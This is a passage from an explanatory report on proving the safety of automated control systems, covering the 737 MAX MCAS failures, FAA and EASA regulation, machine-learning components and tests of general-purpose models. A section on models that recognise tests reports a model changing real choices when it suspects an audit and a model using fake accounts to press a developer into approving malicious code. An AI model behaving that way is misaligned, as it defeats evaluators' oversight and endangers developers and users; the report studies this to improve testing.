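The same method shows how much a simulator trial of MCAS could have established. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, 40 crews each facing the failure represent 4 million hours of flying. Even if all 40 succeeded, the rule of three would allow a crew failure rate of up to 7.5 per cent, or a loss as often as about every 1.3 million hours. Showing that the catastrophic limit is met would take 30,000 crews, all successful. A trial of realistic size can therefore show that a safeguard is bad, but not that crews are reliable enough to be the only protection against a catastrophic fault.

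Testing under extreme conditions is also less informative for software than for a bridge. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no such smooth relationship between stress and failure, so it can handle a heavy load and then fail on an ordinary-looking combination of inputs. The flaw in the A330's computers depended on the timing of the spikes, so larger spikes would not have made it easier to find.

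### Proof and analysis of parts

A formal proof can cover every possible input, including those that no tester would think of. Engineers describe the program and the property they want mathematically, then prove that the program has that property, usually with software that checks each step. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in an Amazon database that extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed. Amazon's engineers reported that formal methods found design bugs they could not find any other way.

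A proof applies to a description of the program, which may leave something out. Bernardi and colleagues show two nearly identical programs, in different programming languages, for multiplying together all the whole numbers up to 30. One gives the right answer, but the other gives a much smaller number because its language stores whole numbers in a limited space. Both would have passed a proof that assumed whole numbers could be any size.

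The choice of which property to prove matters just as much. Engineers could have proved that the original MCAS software did exactly what Boeing specified, including repeating its command whenever the reading stayed high. It would have been more useful to try to prove that no sequence of readings from one sensor could move the stabilizer further than the pilots could counter with the column. The original design lacked that property, and attempting the proof would have shown why.

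Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that proof could yet give nearly complete assurance for any real application. Proof tools have improved a great deal since then, and errors in proofs are now a smaller concern. But a proof may still rest on a description that does not match the real machine, so engineers still have to test the sensors, the hardware and the people.

In a safety assessment, engineers analyze a system by measuring how often each part fails and multiplying the probabilities to calculate how often the whole system will fail. Measuring the parts is practical because they need not be extremely reliable. The result depends on the engineers having identified every way the parts interact and every cause of failure they share.

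Independent failures are harder to achieve in software. Having separate teams write several versions of a program improves reliability, but experiments have found that it helps much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other versions are more likely than usual to fail on it too.

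### Releasing in stages

These methods still leave some uncertainty, and a company can limit the harm by starting with a small deployment. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. The company added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough guide to how fast to expand. If an operator's only evidence is a clean record, and each stage doubles its total experience, the chance of a first failure during the next stage is 50 per cent. If each stage adds only a tenth to the total, the chance is 9 per cent. Stronger evidence from proofs and simulations justifies faster expansion.

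Staged release assumes that early conditions resemble later ones, that someone notices the failures, and that the operator can stop before many more occur. Monitoring is the weak point for automated cars in the United States. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and the IIHS researchers had to reduce 1,692 overlapping records to 977 incidents and then read them one by one, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. Requiring every company to report its driverless mileage would cost little and let regulators spot a worsening crash rate at any of them.

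### When the software changes

The rule of three applies to one system used in one way. Lorenzo Strigini stated this assumption explicitly when he defended the RAND calculation in a discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. If the current version has driven a tenth of them, its own record supports a bound only a tenth as strong.

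Waymo combines the software versions because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. Combining them is reasonable for judging whether the service has been safe so far, but the record is weaker evidence about next month's software. The company says it evaluates every new release against a set of criteria before using it on the road.

Most updates probably make a system safer, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault may be than the old one. Boeing's pilots could have flown the original high-speed MCAS for years without learning what would happen when a later version moved the tail by 2.5 degrees at low speed.

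After each update, engineers can rerun a million simulated encounters overnight and check a proof again, but they can't drive another 271 million miles. For complex systems, this favours methods that engineers can repeat automatically, with mileage as a check on whether those methods work. Engineers can also preserve more of the earlier evidence by keeping the changed part separate and showing that it cannot affect the others.

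### The FAA's estimate after Lion Air 610

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had very little service data to guide its response. It ordered the change to the flight manual nine days after the crash. It then assessed the danger with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, its standard method for aircraft already in service. The FAA estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, or about one every three years, assuming a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

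If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly 648 million hours in that time. A failure occurring at the catastrophic limit would cause 0.65 accidents over those hours, so the FAA's estimate was about 24 times as high. An agency spokesperson later said it had been "clear from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed", according to The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes* (2019).

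The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* attributes the decision to this analysis. In the meantime, passengers' safety depended on pilots following the new instructions. The danger may also have looked small over a few months. If the 15.4 accidents are spread evenly, there is one for every 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. With 350 aircraft in service, the chance of another crash in the next four and a half months would then have been about 1 per cent.

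Ethiopian 302 crashed within that time, and the FAA grounded the fleet only after that crash. By then the fleet had had roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights, according to unofficial industry data in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. With only two accidents, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 0.24 per million flights. But if flights last two hours on average, even that is about five times the rate in the FAA's estimate. A few failures can therefore discredit a safety claim long before there could be enough successes to prove it.

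Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee investigating the crashes, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft as soon as it had the estimate. He said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. HSToday reported that the transport department's Inspector General found the FAA's response in line with its usual process but saw room for improvement. A National Academies of Sciences panel later recommended 13 changes to the process. The FAA had declined to discuss the 737 MAX analysis with the panel.

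Two months after the second crash, the FAA told Congress that "data-driven decision making" had guided its response (*Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). For a failure this rare and severe, waiting for more service data meant waiting for another crash. The FAA already knew how MCAS could bring an aircraft down, but it lacked evidence that ordinary crews could use the new instructions in time. Testing forty unsuspecting crews in a simulator could not have proved that the instructions were good enough, but it might have shown within weeks that they were not. Grounding the fleet until the results were in would have been expensive, but DeFazio was right to expect the FAA to do it.

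## Control systems that contain machine learning

MCAS, which contained no machine learning, compared a sensor reading with a threshold and moved the stabilizer by an amount that Boeing's engineers had fixed in advance. Many newer control systems include a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. In a car, this might be the software that finds pedestrians in a camera image. To train it, engineers collect images, label the pedestrians, and use a computer to adjust the component's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. Ordinary code may still decide when to brake, but it relies on outputs that engineers cannot trace to a written rule.

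### How far the MCAS lessons reach

Several writers draw lessons about AI from MCAS, and some call MCAS itself AI. OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes*, a machine-generated entry in an incident database, does so because MCAS made automated decisions from sensor data. By that reasoning, a thermostat is also AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the European Union's aviation regulator, defines AI more narrowly, as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. MCAS does not meet this definition because it only applied a formula.

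HealthExec's *2 plane crashes, 5 warning points for AI-eager radiology* summarises a commentary by two radiologists, John Mongan and Marc Kohli. They warn that a failing system can be worse than no system. A 737 MAX with MCAS switched off has a slightly lighter control column near a stall, whereas one whose MCAS acts on false data could crash. They also want hospitals to check an AI system's inputs against every reasonable source, test the whole installation and not just the algorithm, tell staff how it fails, and give them an override that stays in effect. This advice doesn't depend on how the software reaches its answer, so it applies equally to learned components.

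Commercial pressure also affects AI development. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with Boeing and with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Normalization of deviance means that people come to accept a practice that breaks a safety norm because nothing has gone wrong yet. AI companies define, run and enforce many of their own safety evaluations, which the paper likens to Boeing staff making findings on the FAA's behalf.

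The comparison is useful, but the paper simplifies the 737 MAX case. It says that Boeing's culture overrode its engineers, who knew the risks. The official investigations mainly found wrong assumptions and information scattered among groups that did not talk to each other. Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence about AI companies would also fit organisations that are learning and adapting. To tell the difference, they suggest checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings or after competitors' moves.

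Other lessons drawn from MCAS fit the case poorly. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, describes MCAS as AI-driven but also as a static set of rules, and faults it for not learning from pilots' corrections. Boeing's repair kept the rules fixed, but made MCAS compare the two sensors and limited how often it could act. Engineers would have found MCAS harder to analyse if it had changed its own behaviour in flight. *Explainable AI*, a 2022 paper, cites the crashes in arguing for methods of explaining AI decisions. But anyone who had read the specification could have explained MCAS, and the problem was that the pilots never received the explanation. With a learned component, a manufacturer can disclose everything it has and still be unable to predict what the component will do with a new input.

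### Transparency without a specification

Operators and regulators can tell almost nothing from a pedestrian detector's internal numbers about whether it will recognise a person carrying a ladder, so they need other information.

Data records describe where the training examples came from, who labelled them and which conditions they cover. A regulator can use these records to find gaps, such as a lack of snow in a detector's training images, without understanding how the detector works. The manufacturer can also state limits, such as the weather and light in which it has shown that the component works. These limits help only if a person or another part of the system can tell when the machine is operating outside them.

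Many learned components also produce a confidence score with each answer. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual success rate, so about 900 of every 1,000 detections scored at 90 per cent are right. Engineers can check this on test data, but the result may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. A component that can only choose among pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle has to divide its confidence among those three, so it may label a loose horse a cyclist with a high score.

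The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants more than this. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A strict reading of this standard would exclude most neural networks that interpret images. A more practical minimum is to record every input and output and the exact version of the software. After an accident, investigators could feed the same image to the same component, change one detail at a time, and see which detail caused the error.

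### Whether explanations help

Software can also explain each answer, for example by highlighting the part of an image that influenced it most. Experiments suggest that these explanations often change how much people rely on the software without helping them recognise its mistakes.

In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, they were right 73 per cent of the time. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with highlighted images. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the highlighting and 9.1 points with it, and the difference between those two figures was not statistically significant. The highlighting could have shown clinicians that a model was using irrelevant parts of the image, but it did little to prevent errors.

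Bansal and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021. Their participants judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school entrance test, with help from AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the combined accuracy of person and AI beyond what a simple confidence score achieved, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

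In a later series of experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. The AI's explanations led people to follow fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, but made little difference when the maze was easy.

None of these experiments involved moving machinery, but they suggest who would benefit from explanations. An explanation is worth having if users can check it faster than they could do the task unaided, and have time to do so. An investigator with a week or an engineer looking for faults before release can do this, but a pilot with three seconds usually cannot. Explanations are therefore a poor reason to classify a hazard as less severe.

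### Errors that look right

A broken sensor's readings often freeze or jump, which reveals the fault, but a learned component's errors are more likely to resemble correct answers. In radiotherapy, software outlines organs on a scan so that staff can aim the beam around them, and an outline that is a few millimetres off still looks like the edge of an organ. *Radiation oncology at crossroads*, a 2025 letter, notes that unusual anatomy or inconsistent images can cause errors in these outlines, and that systematic errors from the training data are hard to detect.

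Rare errors are harder to supervise, and closer attention cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose an automatic landing aid is wrong on one approach in 10,000. The pilots notice 90 per cent of its errors, but they also wrongly override it on one good approach in 100. Over a million approaches, they would correct about 90 errors and interrupt nearly 10,000 good approaches, so more than 99 per cent of their interventions would be mistakes. After enough mistaken interventions, pilots would reasonably become reluctant to intervene and would miss more of the real errors.

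*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which applies lessons from aviation to medicine, proposes training with realistic scenarios and a minimum amount of practice without AI. Both would help people keep the skills they need to take over. They would not help much with a wrong answer that looks right, because even a skilled supervisor needs something to check the answer against. A camera-based landing aid, for example, could show pilots whether its estimate of the runway's position agrees with satellite navigation.

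Engineers can also put fixed rules around a learned component. Ordinary code might block any steering command that would take an aircraft outside a safe range of speeds and angles, and engineers can analyse and test such a limit in the usual way. It would work well against violent or repeated commands like those from MCAS. A similar limit in a car could not detect that a camera had missed a pedestrian, because driving straight on is a normal command, so catching that kind of error requires a different sensor.

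### Inputs outside the training data

Engineers test a learned component on examples they kept out of its training. This shows how well it performs on similar examples, but the result may not hold if conditions in service differ from those in the examples. This difference is called distribution shift.

Suppose a runway detector fails on 0.1 per cent of images in ordinary light and 5 per cent when the sun is low and directly ahead. If low sun makes up 1 per cent of the test images, the overall failure rate is

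*0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.15%*

At an airport where a fifth of landings face a low sun, it is

*0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%*

The same component fails seven times as often. Engineers can predict this increase because they tested the component in low sun. Without low-sun images in the test data, they would have had no figure to put into the formula and would have reported a failure rate of only 0.1 per cent.

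Systems with fixed rules can also encounter conditions their designers did not expect, as the A330's computers did. But engineers can read a rule and look for inputs that would break it. With a learned component, they depend more on collecting the right examples, and small changes to the input that mean nothing to a person can alter its output.

Retraining a machine learning component may change every number in it, whereas engineers can often change one part of conventional software and show that the others are unaffected. Suppose the old version made 100 errors on 10,000 test cases and the new one makes 80. The new version is better on average, but if the two have only 50 errors in common, it fails on 30 cases that the old version handled correctly. A supervisor may have learned to trust the component in one of those cases. Engineers therefore need to compare versions case by case and repeat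 the trials with users. They could not do even this if the component kept learning in service, because the version in use would no longer be the one they had tested.

### EASA's proposed scheme

EASA has developed the most detailed proposals for dealing with these problems in aviation. It grades AI systems by the role they leave to people. The descriptions below come from EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The illustrative examples use a camera that recognises runways.

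| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorts recordings of past landings |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information or decide | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Steers towards the runway while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands a cargo aircraft with nobody aboard |

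The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 depends on whether people can actually oversee the system. A machine-learning version of the original MCAS would nominally be Level 2, because pilots could interrupt it. If they did not know it existed or had too little time to respond, it would in practice be Level 3, and the manufacturer should have to provide the evidence that Level 3 requires. EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

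The scheme has four parts, which *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls building blocks. For the runway camera at Level 2, they would work roughly as follows:

1. **Trustworthiness analysis.** The manufacturer describes what the camera is for, who uses it and what happens if it is wrong, and assigns its level.
2. **AI assurance.** Engineers show that the component does its job within stated conditions. They have to justify the data as well as the software.
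3. **Human factors.** The manufacturer shows that pilots understand the output, receive usable alerts, and can override the camera and recover.
4. **Safety risk mitigation.** If uncertainty remains after the other steps, engineers add protection, such as a monitor or a conventional backup.

The operational design domain states the conditions within which the learned component must work, such as the types of runway, the amount of rain and the angles of sunlight. It also determines which data the engineers have to collect. If the domain includes wet runways at night, the training and test sets need enough examples of wet runways, of runways at night, and of wet runways at night. In service, a monitor switches the camera off when conditions fall outside the domain.

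Such a list is hard to write because ten conditions with five values each give almost 10 million combinations, and the condition that matters may be one nobody thought to include. EASA has supported research into whether data are complete and representative, and whether a model will generalise to new cases. The fourth building block sensibly allows for the uncertainty that these methods cannot yet remove. Even a component that passed a million independent test images without error could, by the rule of three, fail on up to three images in a million, so the system would still need another safeguard against a catastrophic hazard.

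EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match how much people rely on the AI. A tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it should need approval if people act on the output without checking it. This is reasonable provided that the check is real, which can't be assumed, because the clinicians who followed biased models were also supposed to use their own judgement.

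The scheme is still a proposal. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 as part of its response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. The notice covers Levels 1 and 2 in general terms, and EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to write them into the rules for each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace. Affected organisations include manufacturers, airlines, maintenance companies, training schools and air traffic services.

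In June 2026 EASA also issued a draft of its third concept paper, which contains guidance rather than rules and extends the scheme to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. In September EASA still described both documents as steps towards future regulation, so a manufacturer can use them to plan its evidence but cannot yet certify an aircraft by following them alone.

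### The FAA's air-traffic tool

While EASA consults, the FAA is already introducing SMART, an AI tool to help staff in control towers and airline operations centres across the United States manage air traffic. On 13 October 2026, 23 Democratic members of the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that the members were worried that it might be unreliable, interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

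SMART does not move anything itself, so it is not strictly an automated control system. In EASA's scheme, a tool that supports people's decisions would be Level 1. But the evidence on automation bias suggests that some controllers will accept bad recommendations, and a controller who does can affect many aircraft at once.

The lawmakers raised concerns but did not report an accident or a failed test. All of them belonged to the opposition party, and SMART is a signature programme of the transportation secretary and the head of the FAA. Their request is still reasonable. "Hallucinate" usually describes a generative model inventing facts, whereas a tool that only forecasts congestion can make a confident forecast that turns out wrong. These weaknesses need different safeguards, so the review should first establish what kind of AI SMART contains and how its output appears to a controller.

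EASA's questions for new AI systems would then provide a good outline. They cover what staff should not use the system for, whether its tests included abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice when performance declines. The FAA could answer some of them by running SMART alongside the existing process, without showing controllers its advice, and comparing the two on both stormy and quiet days. In a second trial, the FAA would have to show controllers some wrong advice in a simulator and count how often they followed it.

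### General-purpose models: right once or right every time

The learned components described above each do one job. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many, and an engineer might use one to direct a robot. Tests of these models usually measure how often they answer correctly on one try, but a control system has to be right every time.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in 136 groups, each containing four close variants of the same question. They put every question to each model six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times in a row, a total of 16 correct answers.

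| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first and last models in the table are less than seven points apart on a single try and more than 29 points apart on all 16. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so these are not failure rates for everyday use. A person working without tools answered the original question in each group correctly 91 per cent of the time.

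The pattern of errors is more informative for safety than the total. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. It therefore got all 16 attempts right much more often than the 70 per cent of the time expected if each attempt had an independent 97.8 per cent chance of success. Repeating a question it had answered correctly would have added little evidence. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

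Failing one version of a situation only weakly predicted failing close variants of it. In most groups of variants where a leading model made an error, only one version caused trouble, so a tester who checks one example of each situation could easily miss it. For a robot, moving a cup a few centimetres or turning its handle may amount to a new test.

Different models also tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That question accounted for 78 failed attempts, and the other three accounted for 11 in total. An engineer who used one company's model to check another's would therefore get less protection than two independent systems would provide. The same problem arises when separate teams write versions of conventional software.

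Kelly and colleagues' results are also discouraging for human supervisors. About 40 per cent of the failures were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39 per cent of their failures, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent, according to labels assigned by an AI model. People did best on visual questions and worst on arithmetic and logic, while the models did the reverse. A supervisor who pays less attention to tasks that look easy may therefore miss the models' errors.

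Visual errors made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra computing time did little to prevent them. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort cut its all-16 score from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision. A robot depends heavily on vision and often has to act quickly, so slower, more careful reasoning will not solve its main problem. Testers also have to record the effort setting, because changing it can affect the result as much as replacing the model.

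Suppliers sometimes replace a model. The researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash to develop their questions, but Google retired it before the final evaluation and sent requests for it to a newer model. A manufacturer that built a control system around a model on someone else's servers could lose the version it had tested for safety in the same way. It would need a contract that keeps that version available, or its own copy.

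### Models that recognise a test

A test is evidence of how a system will behave in ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way when tested. A general-purpose model may be able to tell that it is being tested and may then act differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers still cannot guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and agents have sometimes not done so, including once during AISI's own testing.

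A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure of how often recognition does affect behaviour, taken from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Reviewers using tools that read the model's internal state judged that, in 43 per cent of the transcripts from one audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say how the choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the model would behave better or worse outside a test, or by how much.

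The rule of three shows how much evidence could be lost. If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a dangerous action, the true rate should be below 0.3 per cent. Suppose the model classified 900 of those runs as likely tests, and that its behaviour in them reveals nothing about real use. Only 100 informative runs remain, and the limit rises to 3 per cent. This is the worst case, but nobody can say how close it is to the truth without measuring how suspected testing changes the model's behaviour.

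During an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. Good results alone cannot settle the question, because either cause would produce them.

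Control systems without any AI have also behaved differently in tests than in normal use. Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that rule deliberately, and investigators eventually found it in the code. A general-purpose model may learn to distinguish tests from normal use without anyone intending it, and investigators could not find a line of code responsible.

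A simple pedestrian detector has no understanding of its situation. It may behave differently in a simulator, but only because the images look different, and engineers can check that by comparing simulated and real pictures of the same scene. For a general-purpose model, testers also have to measure whether it can tell simulation from real use and whether that affects its actions. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured whether models could tell the difference in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, using simulations where the models worked as research assistants at an AI company.

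Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real use, or by letting the model propose actions during real operations without carrying them out. They can also alter the model's internal state so that it no longer recognises a test, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Developers can also monitor the model in service, and often use another AI model to review its actions and written reasoning, but AISI reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. For a machine that can injure someone, a limit on force or speed that does not depend on the model is easier to verify than the model's behaviour when it does not recognise a test.

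## How laws and standards state the three requirements

A law can require a manufacturer to achieve a result, such as a car that drives as safely as a careful person. It can also require a feature, such as a stop button, or a procedure, such as sending the regulator a document. Procedures are the easiest to check, but results matter most to the people at risk. The table compares rules for American airliners, AI and machinery in the European Union, automated cars, and American weapons.

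| Law | Transparency | Human oversight | Realistic testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation Act of 2020 | The manufacturer tells the FAA about any system that can act on the controls by itself, and the manuals describe it | Designs must allow for realistic pilot response times, once the FAA has issued regulations | The FAA decides which tests are necessary |
| EU AI Act | Instructions state accuracy, limits and known risks | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Tests before sale against thresholds set in advance; real-world tests are optional |
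| EU Machinery Regulation | Instructions describe the remaining risks | People can correct a self-learning machine at any time | An independent body assesses learned safety functions |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The car shows its mode and records changes of control | The car asks the driver to take over, and stops if nobody responds | Track tests, a road test and an audit |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Hiding safety information is a crime | The company answers for the driving while the car drives itself | The company shows that the car drives safely and legally |
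| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Operators get clear feedback on the weapon's status | People exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts |

### What American manufacturers must disclose

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the Ethiopian crash. Its disclosure duty is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44704*. Airliner manufacturers must give the FAA five kinds of information:

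1. how a system works and fails, if it can operate a safety-critical control or change the flight path or speed without a command from the crew;
2. the same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle, including how they show their mode;
3. any failure that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic;
4. any handling quality that would break the rules without software to correct it;
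5. the safety assessments for the systems in the first two items, and for any other part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

MCAS fits the first and fourth descriptions. It does not fit the third, because Boeing had graded its failure as major. The first is the strongest of the five because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of how the manufacturer grades its failure.

Manufacturers must also report any design change that would materially alter what they have already submitted, such as raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA must make sure that the manuals describe every system of the first kind and tell crews how to respond when it fails, so Boeing could no longer ask the FAA to leave such a function out.

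Notes to the same section of the U.S. Code address the problem of information being scattered among groups at the FAA. A manufacturer that wants to modify an airliner must start by listing in a single document all the new systems and planned changes it knows of. The FAA must also set up a team for each application, with experts in human factors, flight controls, software and pilot training. Under this rule, Boeing's initial document would have described only the mild, high-speed version of MCAS, so the duty to report later changes matters more.

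The U.S. Code also limits delegation. For a critical design feature, the FAA must review and validate the manufacturer's assumptions about human factors before it delegates any finding or the review of a safety assessment.

The Act's penalties are modest. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, while Boeing's chief technical pilot had worried about costing the company tens of millions. A company may also escape a fine if poor communication between its departments leaves staff unaware of what they should disclose. The staff who briefed the FAA's training group, for example, did not at first know about the wider use of MCAS.

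The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposed detailed regulations for this duty. The agency expected them to add little cost because manufacturers already supply most of the information. The regulations would change, in part, who receives it. A manufacturer sometimes submits its safety assessment to its own employees acting on the FAA's behalf, but the Act requires the information to reach the FAA itself.

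Almost six years after the Act, the regulations are still unfinished. The FAA has applied the duty to new applications through an interim policy since November 2023, which it followed up in March with *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2026). Its September list of recent rules, *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), contains no final version of the regulations. The 2024 proposal would also give companies 90 days to hand over any undisclosed information they have about airliners the FAA has already certified.

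### Response times and the 2024 rule

The Act bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has allowed for realistic pilot response times in abnormal conditions. This ban starts only on the day after the FAA issues the regulations that the Act requires (Abbott, 2021, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*). Abbott, the agency's chief adviser on flight-deck human factors, reported that the FAA was starting with a review of the research on response times. Chandra and colleagues found that this research was limited.

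Congress did not define "realistic" with a number, which was sensible because pilots' reaction times vary with the problem they face. In the A320 simulator study, airline pilots took about four seconds to react to a wind shear warning and 43 seconds to react to blocked airspeed probes. But without a number or an agreed way of measuring, a manufacturer and the FAA can settle on a figure by judgement, as they did for MCAS.

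Much of the 2024 system safety rule predates the 737 MAX. According to the FAA, working groups had recommended that content by 2010, and European regulators adopted their versions between 2003 and 2020. The rule's main new requirement concerns hidden failures, which nobody notices when they occur. A manufacturer must limit the chance that two failures combine to cause a catastrophe if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. It must also make inspections for such failures a mandatory part of maintenance. Other provisions cover jammed flight controls and the loads that failed systems can put on the aircraft's structure.

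On the accident flights, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the crew was the main remaining safeguard. The rule's limits on double failures are therefore less relevant to MCAS than the accompanying guidance that manufacturers should verify their assumptions about crews. Both the limits and the guidance will mostly affect future designs, because an aircraft generally has to meet the standards in force when its manufacturer applied for certification.

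### The NTSB's seven recommendations

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. The table groups them by subject.

| What the NTSB asked for | What followed |
|---|---|
| Reassess the 737 MAX with every alert that could accompany a failure, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed | The FAA reviewed the safety assessments, and Boeing changed MCAS and the crew procedures |
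| Require the same of other US airliners, and encourage foreign regulators to consider it (two recommendations) | The 2024 rule covers new applications and does not reopen assessments that the FAA has already accepted |
| Develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots, then build them into the rules (two recommendations) | The FAA funded research and issued stricter guidance, but the ban on unrealistic response times depends on further regulations |
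| Set standards for displays that help crews diagnose failures, then require them on airliners (two recommendations) | Congress required better alerting systems, but only in designs submitted since 27 December 2020 |

Progress has been fastest on the first recommendation. In September 2020 the NTSB's chairman wrote that the proposed changes to pilot procedures were "generally consistent with the intent" of the board's advice, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Safety board backs FAA on Max fixes*. He called the FAA's expanded safety assessments "positive progress". Progress on the other six has been slower. When the FAA published the 2024 rule, it named four NTSB recommendations that the rule addressed, the most recent from 2014.

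The FAA has therefore done most for the one aircraft that crashed and least to reopen the assessments of other airliners in service. Many of those airliners have flown safely for decades, but the hidden flaw in the A330's computers showed that a long safety record does not prove the original assumptions were right. Because reopening every assessment would be expensive, the FAA could start with failures that resemble MCAS, where a system moves a flight control and the assessment relies on pilots to correct it at once.

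### The 737 MAX 10 and the fleet deadlines

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, according to the Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Ryan describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified under the "full requirements" of the 2020 Act.

However, the FAA had certified the smaller MAX 7 eleven weeks earlier. It had required changes to that model, including new flight-control software and better crew alerts, to meet demands in the Act and NTSB recommendations. The agency's statement, FAA (2026), describes closer supervision than the original 737 MAX received. FAA staff did or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and alerts, whereas the agency had delegated most of the original model's certification plans to Boeing.

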